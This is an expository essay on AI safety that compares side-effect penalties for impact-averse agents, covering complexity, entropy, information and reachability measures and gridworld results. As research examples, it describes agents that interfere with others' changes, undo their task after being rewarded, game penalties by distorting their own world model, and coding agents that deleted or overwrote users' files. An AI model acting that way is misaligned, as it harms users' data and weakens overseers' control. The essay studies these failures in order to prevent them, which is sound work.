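# Which kinds of environmental change count as damage for an impact-averse agent

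## Impact-averse agents and the question of what to penalise

An impact-averse agent is an artificial agent that receives a penalty for changing its environment while pursuing a task. The idea comes from AI safety research, as a remedy for side effects. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes a side effect as a disruption of the environment that the agent's objective does not require. For example, a robot carrying boxes across a room causes a side effect if it breaks a vase it could have walked around.

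The penalty needs a rule for how much each change counts, and finding that rule is the hard part. A robot that burns the only manuscript of a novel alters just a few hundred grams of paper, but it does more damage than one that moves a great deal of air by crossing a room. Some proposed rules measure the physical difference between the actual world and the world as it might have been. Others measure the options that the agent has closed off. A third group measures the structure that a change destroys, using algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how briefly a computer program can describe an object. Its two main candidates are logical depth, the running time that short programs for an object need to produce it, and effective complexity, the length of a concise description of the object's regularities alone. Both are meant to capture a property that a novel has but a blank disk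 and a disk full of noise lack.

### Why not list the harms?

The obvious alternative is to write down what the agent must not do. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, took this approach for planning programs. They imagined a software robot that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without a backup. To prevent this, they proposed a command, dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical statement such as "this file still exists or a copy of it is on tape". A plan satisfies the command if every instance of C that held at the start still holds after each action. Checking this takes little computation, because the time grows with the number of an action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraints. If the robot can only free the disk by deleting valuable files, it refuses the order.

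Listing what to penalise still works where someone can specify the harmful actions. *RLVP* (2026) describes a training method that penalises specific, checkable actions. Compared with training on outcomes alone, it cut an agent's destructive actions by a factor of six. The agent also issued more productive commands, so the reduction did not come from inactivity.

A list of side effects to penalise would have to be long. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that there may be many different kinds of "vase". The robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls. An objective that mentions only the box leaves the robot indifferent to all of this, so it will accept a major disruption for a tiny gain in speed. *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that a blacklist is also fragile when an agent gains the ability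 to affect new things.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a designer can usually patch an objective against any one failure after spotting it, but that the space of possible failures is too large to search in advance. They then prove a lower limit on how many bits of information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely. This limit is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer must supply so that the agent can reach at least one, since most will be out of reach. For a coding agent, where one outcome is a whole future of prompts and logs, they estimate the first factor at perhaps terabytes and the second at perhaps millions or billions.

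The theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about neighbouring outcomes. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes, but not between them. The theorem also assumes that, given the designer's preferences, the objective does not depend on the environment in which the agent will act. A penalty for departing from what would have happened anyway seems to escape this last assumption, because its baseline comes from the environment. Penalising change in general relies on the present state of the world being a decent guide to what people want, a possibility that the theorem's assumptions exclude.

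There are reasons to penalise change in general. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average, because they disrupt a status quo that may already reflect human preferences. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into one part for the task and one for how the agent treats everything else. Designers know a lot about the first part, since they built the agent for the task. The second would have to cover everything that could go wrong beyond the task, and a general penalty on change is a rough substitute for it. Another hope, described on Arbital, is that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that an agent could learn, whereas "avoid bad effects" has none. But even if side effects are negative on average, some may be good. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent that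 found a free way to sequester carbon dioxide ought to use it, and a penalty on all change would discourage it from doing so.

The problem persists with language models. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) introduces the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes an innocent task but does unintended harm along the way, such as deleting unrelated files. The finished task may reassure the user enough that nobody looks for the damage.

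### The penalised reward

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step t the environment is in a state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment moves to a new state s_{t+1}, possibly with some randomness. The agent also receives a number r(s_t, a_t), the reward, which measures success at the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from it, so that the agent's total reward at each step is

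r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

The baseline s′ is the state with which the formula compares the actual state. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two as a number, and the factor β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had earlier used the same form for a whole course of action, U = u − μR, with an upper limit on the task utility u but none on the penalty R. Without that limit, a powerful agent could offset the penalty for any amount of impact by succeeding enough at its task.

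Three baselines dominate the literature.

- The starting state, s′_t = s_0: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction, s′_t = s_t^(0): the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. Krakovna and colleagues model this with a "noop" action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein go further back and use the world in which the agent never came on at all, say because an unstable gas interrupted the signal in its power-on wire.
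- Stepwise inaction, s′_t = s_t^(t−1): the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing instead of its last action. Some harm takes time to appear, as when the agent sets a vase on a moving conveyor belt, so this baseline needs a comparison of the two futures that follow if the agent stays idle from then on.

A badly chosen baseline gives the agent new incentives, such as to stop other people from changing anything or to undo the task after collecting the reward.

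Two examples from Krakovna and colleagues show how the penalty is meant to work. In one, the agent must get from A to B quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible acts would save the vase but also forbid the omelette. A penalty can protect the vase and still allow the omelette. Suppose that the broken vase and the broken eggs each score d = 1, that the agent is penalised once for each, that the detour around the vase reduces reward by 0.1, and that the omelette earns a reward of 10. With β = 1, the agent walks around the vase, because breaking it would save only 0.1 in reward and incur a penalty of 1. It also breaks the eggs, because the reward of 10 exceeds the penalty of 1. Any β between 0.1 and 10 gives the same two results, but with a lower β the agent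 breaks the vase, and with a higher one it doesn't make the omelette.

Real tasks may leave a much narrower range for β, and Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers it step by step can jump straight from an idle agent to an unsafe one. Even a good β doesn't help if d is wrong. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and earns reward for the rate of production. It can choose among many reactions, some of which give off harmless waste such as oxygen and others toxic waste, and d is the mass of waste released. The system then favours whichever reaction yields the most product for the least waste by mass, and that waste may be mostly poison. Setting β high enough shuts the plant down, but at lower values the system still lets the poison out. No value of β makes it prefer a large amount of oxygen to a small amount of toxin, because d measures only mass.

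So the question here is how to choose d: what makes one difference between two states damage and another harmless? According to the 2019 essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, an event must change something physically to have an impact, but many physical changes have no impact.

### States as strings of bits

Any measure of complexity needs the state of the world as a string of zeros and ones. A disk already holds such a string, but for a room one has to choose which quantities to record, how precisely, and in what order. The most detailed record, the room's microstate, gives the position and velocity of every particle. A room of 50 cubic metres contains roughly 10^27 molecules of air, so even at one bit per molecule the record of the air is about 10^20 times as long as the text of a long novel. If d counted changed bits at this level, a draught would count as a larger change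 than the burning of a library.

The usual cure is coarse-graining, which groups microstates into classes (macrostates) and treats all members of a class as the same. A description of the air by its temperature and pressure is a coarse-graining: an enormous number of molecular arrangements share the same two readings. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the idea to whole worlds. They pick a long list of variables, with examples such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and write V_w for the values that these variables take in world w. Two worlds v and w fall into the same cell if V_v = V_w. With X for "the AI was turned on" and ¬X for "it was not", their penalty is

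R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|,

the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any cell. They think the list would need millions or billions of variables to hold a superintelligent agent in check.

But someone has to choose the variables, and that choice can decide what counts as damage. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan is either a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the state represents it. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a coarse-graining that tracks only big objects such as mountains and planets. An AI works out that its actions have nudged the Earth, and that within a billion years the planets will follow noticeably different orbits. Measured this way, killing every human would have a negligible impact by comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that the variables must reflect what humans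 care about, and Krakovna likewise told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure that ignores human values probably cannot be useful. Algorithmic information theory is appealing because it might find the valuable structure in the string itself, without anyone having to list the variables that matter.

Its basic quantity is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer output x and halt. A universal computer can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. A string of 8 million zeros has a very low K, because "print 0 eight million times" is a short program. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, but a file compressor gives an upper limit, because the compressed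 file and the decompressor together form a program that outputs x.

A program that can also read a second string y may need far fewer bits to produce x, and the conditional complexity K(x|y) is the smallest number of bits with which it can do so. Let y be the first edition of a long novel and x a second edition that corrects a hundred misprints. Without y, the program may need 2 million bits. With y, it needs only a list of the hundred positions and new letters, which takes about 3,000 bits. K(x|y) and K(y|x) can differ greatly. If x is instead the first chapter of y, K(x|y) is tiny because the program only has to copy the start of y, while K(y|x) is nearly as large as the complexity of the whole book.

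Random strings have high K, which can be shown by counting. There are 2^n strings of length n, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a K below n − k. For a record of 8 million coin tosses, the chance that some program more than 20 bits shorter than the record can reproduce it is less than one in a million. High K therefore indicates a lack of pattern rather than value, and a disk of pure noise has a higher K than any novel of the same length.

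K depends on the choice of universal computer, but only up to a constant. If computer A can run an interpreter for computer B, adding that interpreter to the front of any program for B makes it a program for A. For any string, K on A therefore exceeds K on B by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same holds in the other direction. If the interpreter is 100,000 bits long, a complexity of 2 million bits can shift by up to 5%. For a string of a few hundred bits, the constant can be far larger than the string itself, so the K of a single short string means very little.

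### Seven test changes

A deviation measure d should agree with common sense on easy cases before anyone trusts it with hard ones. The seven changes below test whether it does. In each, the baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the result depends only on d.

Four of them concern a novel of one million characters, or about 170,000 words. At eight bits per character, it takes up 8 million bits. A good compressor reduces it to about 2 million, which is an adequate estimate of its K. The only copy is on one disk, and nobody knows the novel by heart.

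1. The agent shatters a vase. This is damage, if of a modest kind. Every atom of the vase is still in the room.

2. The agent reshuffles a deck of cards that was already in random order. This is harmless, provided that nobody is in the middle of a game. A deck has 52! or about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, and it takes about 226 bits to specify one of them, before the shuffle and after.

3. The agent stirs the air in a room. This is harmless too, although some 10^27 molecules end up in new places and no other change on the list moves nearly so many things. The air settles at almost the same temperature and pressure as before.

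4. The agent overwrites the text with random bits. This is damage, and the loss is total. The disk now holds a string whose K is close to 8 million, four times the figure for the novel.

5. The agent overwrites the text with zeros. A reader has lost exactly as much as in change 4 and has no reason to prefer a blank disk to a noisy one. K, however, has moved the other way and fallen almost to nothing.

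6. The agent encrypts the text with a random key of 256 bits. If it keeps the key on another device, the change is an inconvenience at most. If it erases the key, the result is for practical purposes as bad as change 4, because nobody can try 2^256 keys. The disk holds the same bits in both versions. A measure that looks only at the disk must get one of them wrong.

7. The agent replaces the text with another novel, equally long and equally good, that also exists nowhere else. Intuition is least steady here. The author has lost her book and would certainly call it damage. Someone who had read neither novel might think the world no poorer. What the change tests is whether d responds to the loss of this particular structure or only to the total amount of structure left.

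AI agents already alter files in ways that closely resemble the changes to the text. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, and analysed the impact in the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Bad writes were the most common kind of impact, at 44%. Agents truncated files to zero bytes, which is essentially change 5, and replaced real content with placeholder stubs or generated data, a lower-quality version of change 7. Deletions made up another 39%. Among the reports that show whether recovery was possible, 40% describe a permanent loss of some or all of the data.

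## Damage as amount of change, disorder or lost information

### Distance moved

The most literal deviation measure adds up how far things have moved. One such penalty, discussed on Arbital, sums the distances between where each atom ends up and where it would have been expected to be if the agent had done nothing. Counting the affected atoms instead would not work, because even a twitching thumb exerts a tiny gravitational pull on atoms across the galaxy.

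The sum has a similar problem, because air and weather are chaotic, so tiny differences soon grow into large ones. Suppose the robot crosses a room of 50 cubic metres. Each molecule it pushes aside collides with others at slightly different angles, and soon a molecule's position is unrelated to where it would have been. Two random points in a cube of that size are about 2.4 metres apart on average, so the air's 2 × 10^27 atoms contribute roughly 5 × 10^27 atom-metres. Stirring the air on purpose or shattering the vase adds almost nothing to that. A kilogram of glass contains about 3 × 10^25 atoms, and if they all fall by a metre, the total rises by less than 1%. Overwriting the novel moves hardly any atoms, whether the agent writes noise, zeros or another novel.

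The penalty therefore has nearly the same value D for every action except doing nothing. The agent does nothing unless some action earns more than βD, in which case it picks the action that earns the most, as though there were no penalty. Arbital calls this chaotic permissiveness. A butterfly's wingbeat can lead to a hurricane a year later, so an agent whose every action already changes the future weather incurs no extra penalty for causing a hurricane on purpose. The agent might also build a weather-control system to stop its later actions from disturbing the weather.

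Lindner and colleagues expect the problem to grow as agents get better at prediction. An agent with a crude model of the world foresees few consequences of a step across the room, while one with a powerful physics engine foresees that the step will rearrange the atmosphere. Arbital warns that the penalty could therefore work well in training but fail later, once the agent is too capable to shut down. Limiting the agent's foresight is a poor remedy because the agent needs foresight to avoid side effects.

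Averaging over time removes some of the chaos. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a test environment on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. To measure side effects, they simulate the grid with and without the agent, continue both simulations for 1,000 steps after the episode ends, and record how often each location holds each type of cell. They then calculate the earth-mover distance between the two sets of averages, which is the smallest total change that turns one set into the other. Moving a cell counts for more the farther it goes, up to a limit of one unit, and adding or removing a cell counts as one unit. Two chaotic regions with similar densities are a small distance apart, so the equivalent of stirring air counts as a small side effect.

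Wainwright and Eckersley call their measure somewhat ad hoc and intend it only for testing agents, not for training them. It also doesn't capture pattern, so destroying an intricate arrangement of cells scores no higher than destroying a shapeless clump with the same averages. A text stays the same from one moment to the next, so averaging over time would have no effect, and the measure would just compare the old and new versions position by position.

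### Change that someone could foresee or detect

Armstrong and Levinstein start from the same difficulty. They write that it matters little if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise be. Their coarse-grained penalty is the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any cell, so it compares probabilities instead of positions. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly because of that, and Alice wins. The AI could not have predicted this, so its estimate of Alice's chances is much the same whether or not it is on, and the penalty stays small. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this correct, since many minor events could have swung such an election.

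An AI that deliberately steers a hurricane towards a city, however, knows where the storm will go, so the probability of a storm there rises sharply. The penalty rises too, provided that the list of variables includes the weather in that city. Naiff and Goel also want to penalise only predictable impact. Lifting a finger can alter the weather, or delay a conception by seconds so that a different person is born, but nobody who talks about avoiding side effects has such effects in mind.

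Arbital objects that this confuses the world with the agent's knowledge of it, and might let the agent release poison as long as it doesn't know who will get hurt. The agent may be unable to foresee who will die, but it can foresee how many, so it would be penalized for the poison if the variables included the death rate. Naiff and Goel raise a problem that is harder to fix. If only foreseen changes count, the agent gains by altering its own model of the world until it foresees fewer of them. Lindner and colleagues add that coarse variables do not remove the chaos, since tomorrow's weather is a coarse variable and is still chaotic. An advanced agent may also need to change how it represents the world to predict well, and the designer then loses control over how coarse the variables are.

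Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals is to ask how much it would matter to know that the AI was on. They take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, which assign a value to each possible future, and a large set ℱ of facts about the world. With X for "the AI was turned on", the penalty is

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|,

where the maximum runs over every utility function u′ in 𝒰 and every collection S of facts from ℱ. If the AI has had a low impact, then whatever else one knows, learning that it was on changes the expected value of the future very little by any of these standards. To choose 𝒰, they suggest having a superintelligence pick functions that are likely to include everything people might care about. Human preferences then enter through the choice of 𝒰.

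They also consider undetectability. If no record remains of someone who lived in London in the nineteenth century, that person probably had a very low impact. To measure this, they imagine giving an ideal reasoner a random sample of all the data in the world 50 years from now. They ask what fraction ρ of the data it needs before the evidence favours "the AI was on" over "the AI was off", or the reverse, by more than ten to one. A smaller ρ means a larger impact, so the penalty should rise as ρ falls. By this measure, erasing a novel does more damage if the book would have become famous, because its absence would affect much of the data. If it would have stayed unread on its disk for 50 years, the reasoner would have to find those 8 million bits among all the other data in the world.

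### Disorder

Entropy is a natural thing to penalise, because a broken vase and a disk full of noise both look disordered. The Boltzmann entropy of a macrostate is S = k ln W, where k is a constant and W is the number of microstates in it. *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version* (2019) illustrates this with gas released from a small box into a large one. The gas spreads out because far more microstates have the molecules spread through the large box than gathered in the small one. Entropy can also be measured in bits. According to *Entropy and perpetual computers*, N molecules of an ideal gas expanding from volume V₁ to volume V₂ gain N log₂(V₂/V₁) bits, which is one bit per molecule when the volume doubles.

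The Shannon entropy of a message source is the lowest average number of bits per outcome that any code can achieve. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is H = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)). *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the other four, 1/64. Numbering the horses and reporting the winner's number takes three bits per race. A code that assigns shorter codewords to likelier winners takes two bits on average, which is the entropy.

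Boltzmann's definition of entropy requires a macrostate, and Shannon's requires a probability distribution. Kolmogorov complexity is the counterpart for a single object and requires neither. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) shows that the average Kolmogorov complexity of a source's messages equals the source's Shannon entropy up to a constant. The shortest programs are themselves a code, so their average length cannot be below the entropy. It also cannot be much higher, because a program can consist of the best code's decoder followed by the encoded message. *Thermodynamic Entropy as Information* (2025) also finds that the number of bits needed to describe a simulated microstate of a material at finite precision, counted with a compression algorithm, matches the material's thermodynamic entropy.

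Suppose, then, that d is the rise in K. The shuffled deck correctly scores zero, and stirred air correctly scores about zero, but the measure fails on the novel. Overwriting the novel with random bits incurs a penalty of 6 million, while overwriting it with zeros gives the agent a bonus of 2 million, even though both destroy the whole text. Taking the absolute value of the change removes the bonus but still makes noise three times as bad as zeros. Replacing the novel with another of the same complexity scores zero with or without the absolute value.

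The change of sign is correct for thermodynamics. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010) argues that K(x) − K(y) measures the work needed to turn x into y by the most efficient process. Clearing a disk takes work, and filling a blank one with noise can in principle yield work. But the amount of work a change takes or yields doesn't show what a reader has lost.

If the penalty covered the entropy of the whole world, order gained on the disk could not hide disorder elsewhere, but the total would consist mostly of waste heat. When a one-kilogram vase falls a metre, about 10 joules end up as heat, which at room temperature adds some 3 × 10^21 bits of entropy. The figure would be nearly the same if the vase landed on a cushion and survived. A disk that draws 5 watts and takes a hundredth of a second to overwrite the novel gives off 0.05 joules of heat, which adds nearly 2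 × 10^19 bits, and it would give off as much while making a backup copy.

Living things also show that a more ordered state is not always more valuable. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, compares a human body with a vat of nitroglycerine. The body is more complex, but it has less free energy, the energy available to do work, which falls as entropy rises at a fixed temperature. A bottle of sterile nutrient broth likewise has more free energy than the bacterial culture that grows in it after a single bacterium gets in. An agent that protected free energy would therefore favor the nitroglycerine over the person and keep the broth sterile. K is also a poor measure of value. Bennett notes that a genome contains less information than a random string of the same length, because it has to encode a viable organism and most sequences don't. Its K reflects the features that viability doesn't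 determine, such as evolutionary accidents that could just as well have gone another way.

A learned measure of disorder avoids some of these results. In *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019), Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues have an agent act at random, and they train a function h of the state to increase as much as possible over time on average, with a limit on its growth. States that tend to come later, such as those with more broken vases, get higher values. The agent then receives a penalty of β · max{h(s_t) − h(s_{t−1}), 0} at each step, which penalises only moves towards such states. In one test environment, breaking a hundred vases raised h about a hundred times as much as breaking one.

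Which changes raise h depends on the training data. Rahaman and colleagues note that if the data came from a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, h might rise when a vase is mended, so they use random actions instead. For the novel, the result then depends on which actions the random agent can take. If it can delete files with a single command, it will often do so and never restore them, so h will rise when text disappears. If it can only type random characters, it will fill blank disks with gibberish, and h may well fall when a disk is cleared. Where everything is reversible, as with a billiard ball on a frictionless table, h is constant and carries no information.

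### Lost information

The novel cannot be recovered from either noise or zeros. This suggests measuring how much information it would take to restore the baseline x from the actual state y, which is the conditional complexity K(x|y). For the novel, K(before|after) is about 2 million bits whether the agent writes noise or zeros. It is only slightly lower if the agent writes another novel, because the two share much of their vocabulary. Processing the actual state cannot recover the lost information. Bédard proves an inequality of this kind for Shannon's theory, showing that nothing computed from a message Y contains more information about X than Y itself does.

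*Normalized Information Distance* (2008) rejects K(x|y) as a distance because it is asymmetric. A program that outputs nothing is short whatever its input, so by this measure a long random string would be close to the empty one. Bennett and colleagues therefore define the information distance as max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}. They show that, up to a small error, this is the length of the shortest program that can turn x into y and y into x.

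The table gives approximate scores for the seven test changes. The vase's score is calculated assuming that the cracks have an area of 100 square centimetres and that each square measuring 0.1 millimetres on a side adds one random bit. Scores given as "near 0" exclude the length of the short programs involved.

| Test change | What the record contains | Change in K (bits) | K(before given after) | Information distance |
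|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vase shattered | shapes, to 0.1 mm | +1 million | near 0 | 1 million |
| 2. Deck reshuffled | order of the cards | 0 | 226 | 226 |
| 3. Air stirred | positions, to 1 nm | near 0 | 7 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^27 |
| 4. Text to random bits | the text | +6 million | 2 million | 8 million |
| 5. Text to zeros | the text | −2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| 6. Text encrypted | the text | +256 | near 0 | 256 |
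| 7. Text replaced | the text | near 0 | just under 2 million | just under 2 million |

The asymmetry of K(before|after) is an advantage in a damage penalty, although it means the measure is not a distance. Information distance rates overwriting with noise as four times as bad as overwriting with zeros, because the noise is 8 million bits of new information. It would also penalise an agent as heavily for writing a novel on a blank disk as for erasing a novel.

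Breaking the vase scores surprisingly low on lost information. Because the fracture surfaces match, a short program can try every way of fitting the shards together until they form a whole, and it then needs only a few more bits to specify where the vase stood. K does not count the program's running time, so encrypting data and losing the key also scores low. Information distance gives the broken vase a higher score, but only because the cracks are new, so engraving an equally intricate random pattern on the vase would score about the same.

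Shuffling the deck loses 226 bits, far fewer than the 2 million lost with the novel. At two bits per character, one shuffled deck counts as much as the loss of a 113-character sentence, and about 9,000 shuffled decks count as much as the loss of the novel.

Stirring the air in a room loses far more information. Suppose the record divides the room into cells one nanometre across, so small that hardly any hold more than one molecule. Recording which of the 5 × 10^28 cells hold the 10^27 molecules then takes about 7 bits per molecule, even if the record treats the molecules as interchangeable. Stirring makes the old arrangement unrecoverable at this precision, which loses 7 × 10^27 bits, or more than 10^21 novels' worth. Crossing the room has the same effect, so chaotic permissiveness also arises when damage is measured as lost information.

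No other distance of the same kind can avoid this. Bennett and colleagues call a distance admissible if it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, can be approximated ever more closely from above by a computer, and does not place too many strings close to any one string. The last condition requires that, for each x, the sum of 2^(−D(x,y)) over all other strings y be less than 1. They prove that, up to a constant, no admissible distance is smaller than information distance. So if two objects are close under any admissible distance, they are also close under information distance. The positive and negative prints of a photograph differ in every bit, yet their information distance is tiny, because "invert every bit" is a short program. But the theorem also means that every admissible distance between the two records of the air is at least about 7 × 10^27. A measure can treat them as nearly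 the same only if it breaks the last condition and counts an enormous number of strings as close, as coarse-graining does.

Greater precision leads to the opposite problem. *On the Emergence of the Microcanonical Description from a Pure State* recounts an argument by the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs that entropy never changes unless one coarse-grains the microstates. As a system evolves, the set of states it might be in spreads into an increasingly tangled shape, but its volume stays the same. No information about the exact microstate is lost, because the laws of classical mechanics also run backwards. Given the exact state of a sealed room, a program could run those laws back to the moment before the agent acted, substitute inaction and run them forward again. That program would be short even if the agent had burned a manuscript in the room. At perfect precision, therefore, every change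 loses almost no information, while at one nanometre almost all the lost information is about air.

The measure gives sensible results only if the record contains every letter of the novel but just the temperature and pressure of the air. In the discussion printed with Bennett's paper, the physicist Wojciech Zurek says that observers who can communicate easily will agree on which coarse-grainings are simple, and therefore on how much entropy there is. That agreement may be enough to choose a description of the air, but a simple physical coarse-graining of a printed page, such as the average amount of ink per square centimetre, would also erase the text.

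### Information shared between parts

Some of the trouble comes from counting every bit equally. Bennett considers an alternative that counts only the information that distant parts of an object share. The mutual information of x and y is

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

the number of bits saved by describing the two together instead of separately. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal share a great deal, since both contain the same genome with the same evolutionary accidents. Bennett puts the amount for a higher organism at 100 million bits or more. The parts of a book are related too, because they have a common history and have to work together. In a crystal, distant parts do line up, but they share only the few bits that specify the orientation and position of the lattice.

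This measure does well on many of the test changes. Distant parts of the air in a room share very little information, so stirring the air destroys almost none. Bennett notes that mutual information, unlike entropy, also approaches a finite limit as the coarse-graining gets finer, so a more precise record would not inflate the score. The two halves of a shuffled deck share about 49 bits, because the cards in one half determine which cards are in the other, and reshuffling leaves that number unchanged. The halves of the novel share names, vocabulary and plot. The halves of a string of noise share no such content, and two runs of zeros contain almost no information to share, so overwriting the novel with either destroys nearly all of its mutual information. Replacing the novel with another still counts as no damage if the new one's halves share as much information as the old one's.

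But this measure counts breaking the vase as a gain in information. Bennett points out that pulverising glass with a hammer creates a three-dimensional jigsaw puzzle, whose random fracture surfaces match atom for atom. Two samples of the powder share information in proportion to the area of matching surface between them. If each square nanometre carries one bit, the vase's 100 square centimetres of cracks would create 10^16 bits of mutual information, as much as 5 billion novels contain. A penalty that counted only losses would let the agent smash vases freely. Under one that let gains offset losses, a single broken vase would cancel the destruction of every library on Earth.

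Bennett's other example shows that glass is not a special case. Enzymes copy random, biologically meaningless strands of DNA, and someone stirs the solution. Two spoonfuls of the solution then have measurably less than twice the entropy of one, because many strands in one spoonful have copies in the other. Bennett rejects mutual information as a measure of organisation because such trivial processes can quickly produce large amounts of it.

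## Damage as lost options: reachability and attainable utility

A deviation measure can also compare what the agent could still do from each of two states, rather than how the states differ physically. If the agent moves the vase to another shelf, it can move the vase back, but if the vase breaks, no action can make it hold flowers again. These penalties need a model of which states lead to which others, but not a measure of distance or disorder.

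### States within reach

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N].

Here π is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and N is the number of steps π takes to get from x to y. The maximum runs over all policies, and E averages over any randomness in the environment. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make distant states count as less reachable. With γ = 0.99, R is 0.90 for a state 10 steps away, 0.37 for one 100 steps away and 0 for one the agent can never reach. With γ = 1, delay doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

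The simplest penalty built from this is unreachability, the difficulty of getting from the actual state s back to the baseline s′:

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′).

Any irreversible act raises this penalty to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases at once is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that breaking an egg would receive the same penalty as setting the kitchen on fire. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette would then have no further reason to be careful.

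Relative reachability looks at every state instead of just the baseline:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where x runs over all |S| states of the environment. This is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach states. A state that has become easier to reach contributes zero, so gains never make up for losses.

Suppose a room contains k vases, which the agent can break but not mend, and a state records only which vases are whole. There are 2^k states. While every vase is whole, the agent can reach all of them, because it can break any selection it likes. After it has broken j vases, it can reach only 2^(k−j). With γ = 1, the penalty is therefore

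d_RR = (2^k − 2^(k−j)) / 2^k = 1 − 2^(−j).

The penalty is 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three, so it rises with each vase but soon levels off. The eleventh vase adds less than 0.0005, and the penalty for breaking a hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. The number of vases in the room doesn't affect the penalty, so breaking the only vase is penalized as much as breaking one of a million.

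### Interference, offsetting and the box in the corner

Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures in gridworlds, small environments made of squares. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which learns from experience a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state. The tests combined three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) with three deviation measures. The third measure was attainable utility, which compares how much reward the agent could still collect under various reward functions. They ran each combination with 20 random seeds.

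In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent heads for a goal square. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Eating sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop the customer from eating it, which is called interference. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led to interference. Unreachability did not, only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty stayed at 1.

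In the Vase environment, a vase on a belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline. Several penalties led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the points and put the vase back on the belt. Undoing the result of the task like this is called offsetting. One version of relative reachability, which used γ = 1 and counted only losses, avoided offsetting because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty.

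The Box environment tests whether a penalty distinguishes between larger and smaller irreversible effects. A box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it sideways. The agent can't restore the exact starting position on either route, so the unreachability penalty is 1 for both, and an agent with this penalty takes the shorter one. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner route, because that route rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

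| Measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | box in the corner | box in the corner; offsetting if γ < 1 | box in the corner |
| Relative reachability | interference | offsetting, except with γ = 1 and only losses counted | no failures |
| Attainable utility | interference | offsetting, though one version sometimes avoided it | no failures |

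These results show each penalty at its best, because the experimenters tuned the weight β for every combination. They tried eight values, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent. That score reflected what the designers wanted, so the tuning relied on knowing which behaviour was harmful. A designer in a new environment would not have that knowledge.

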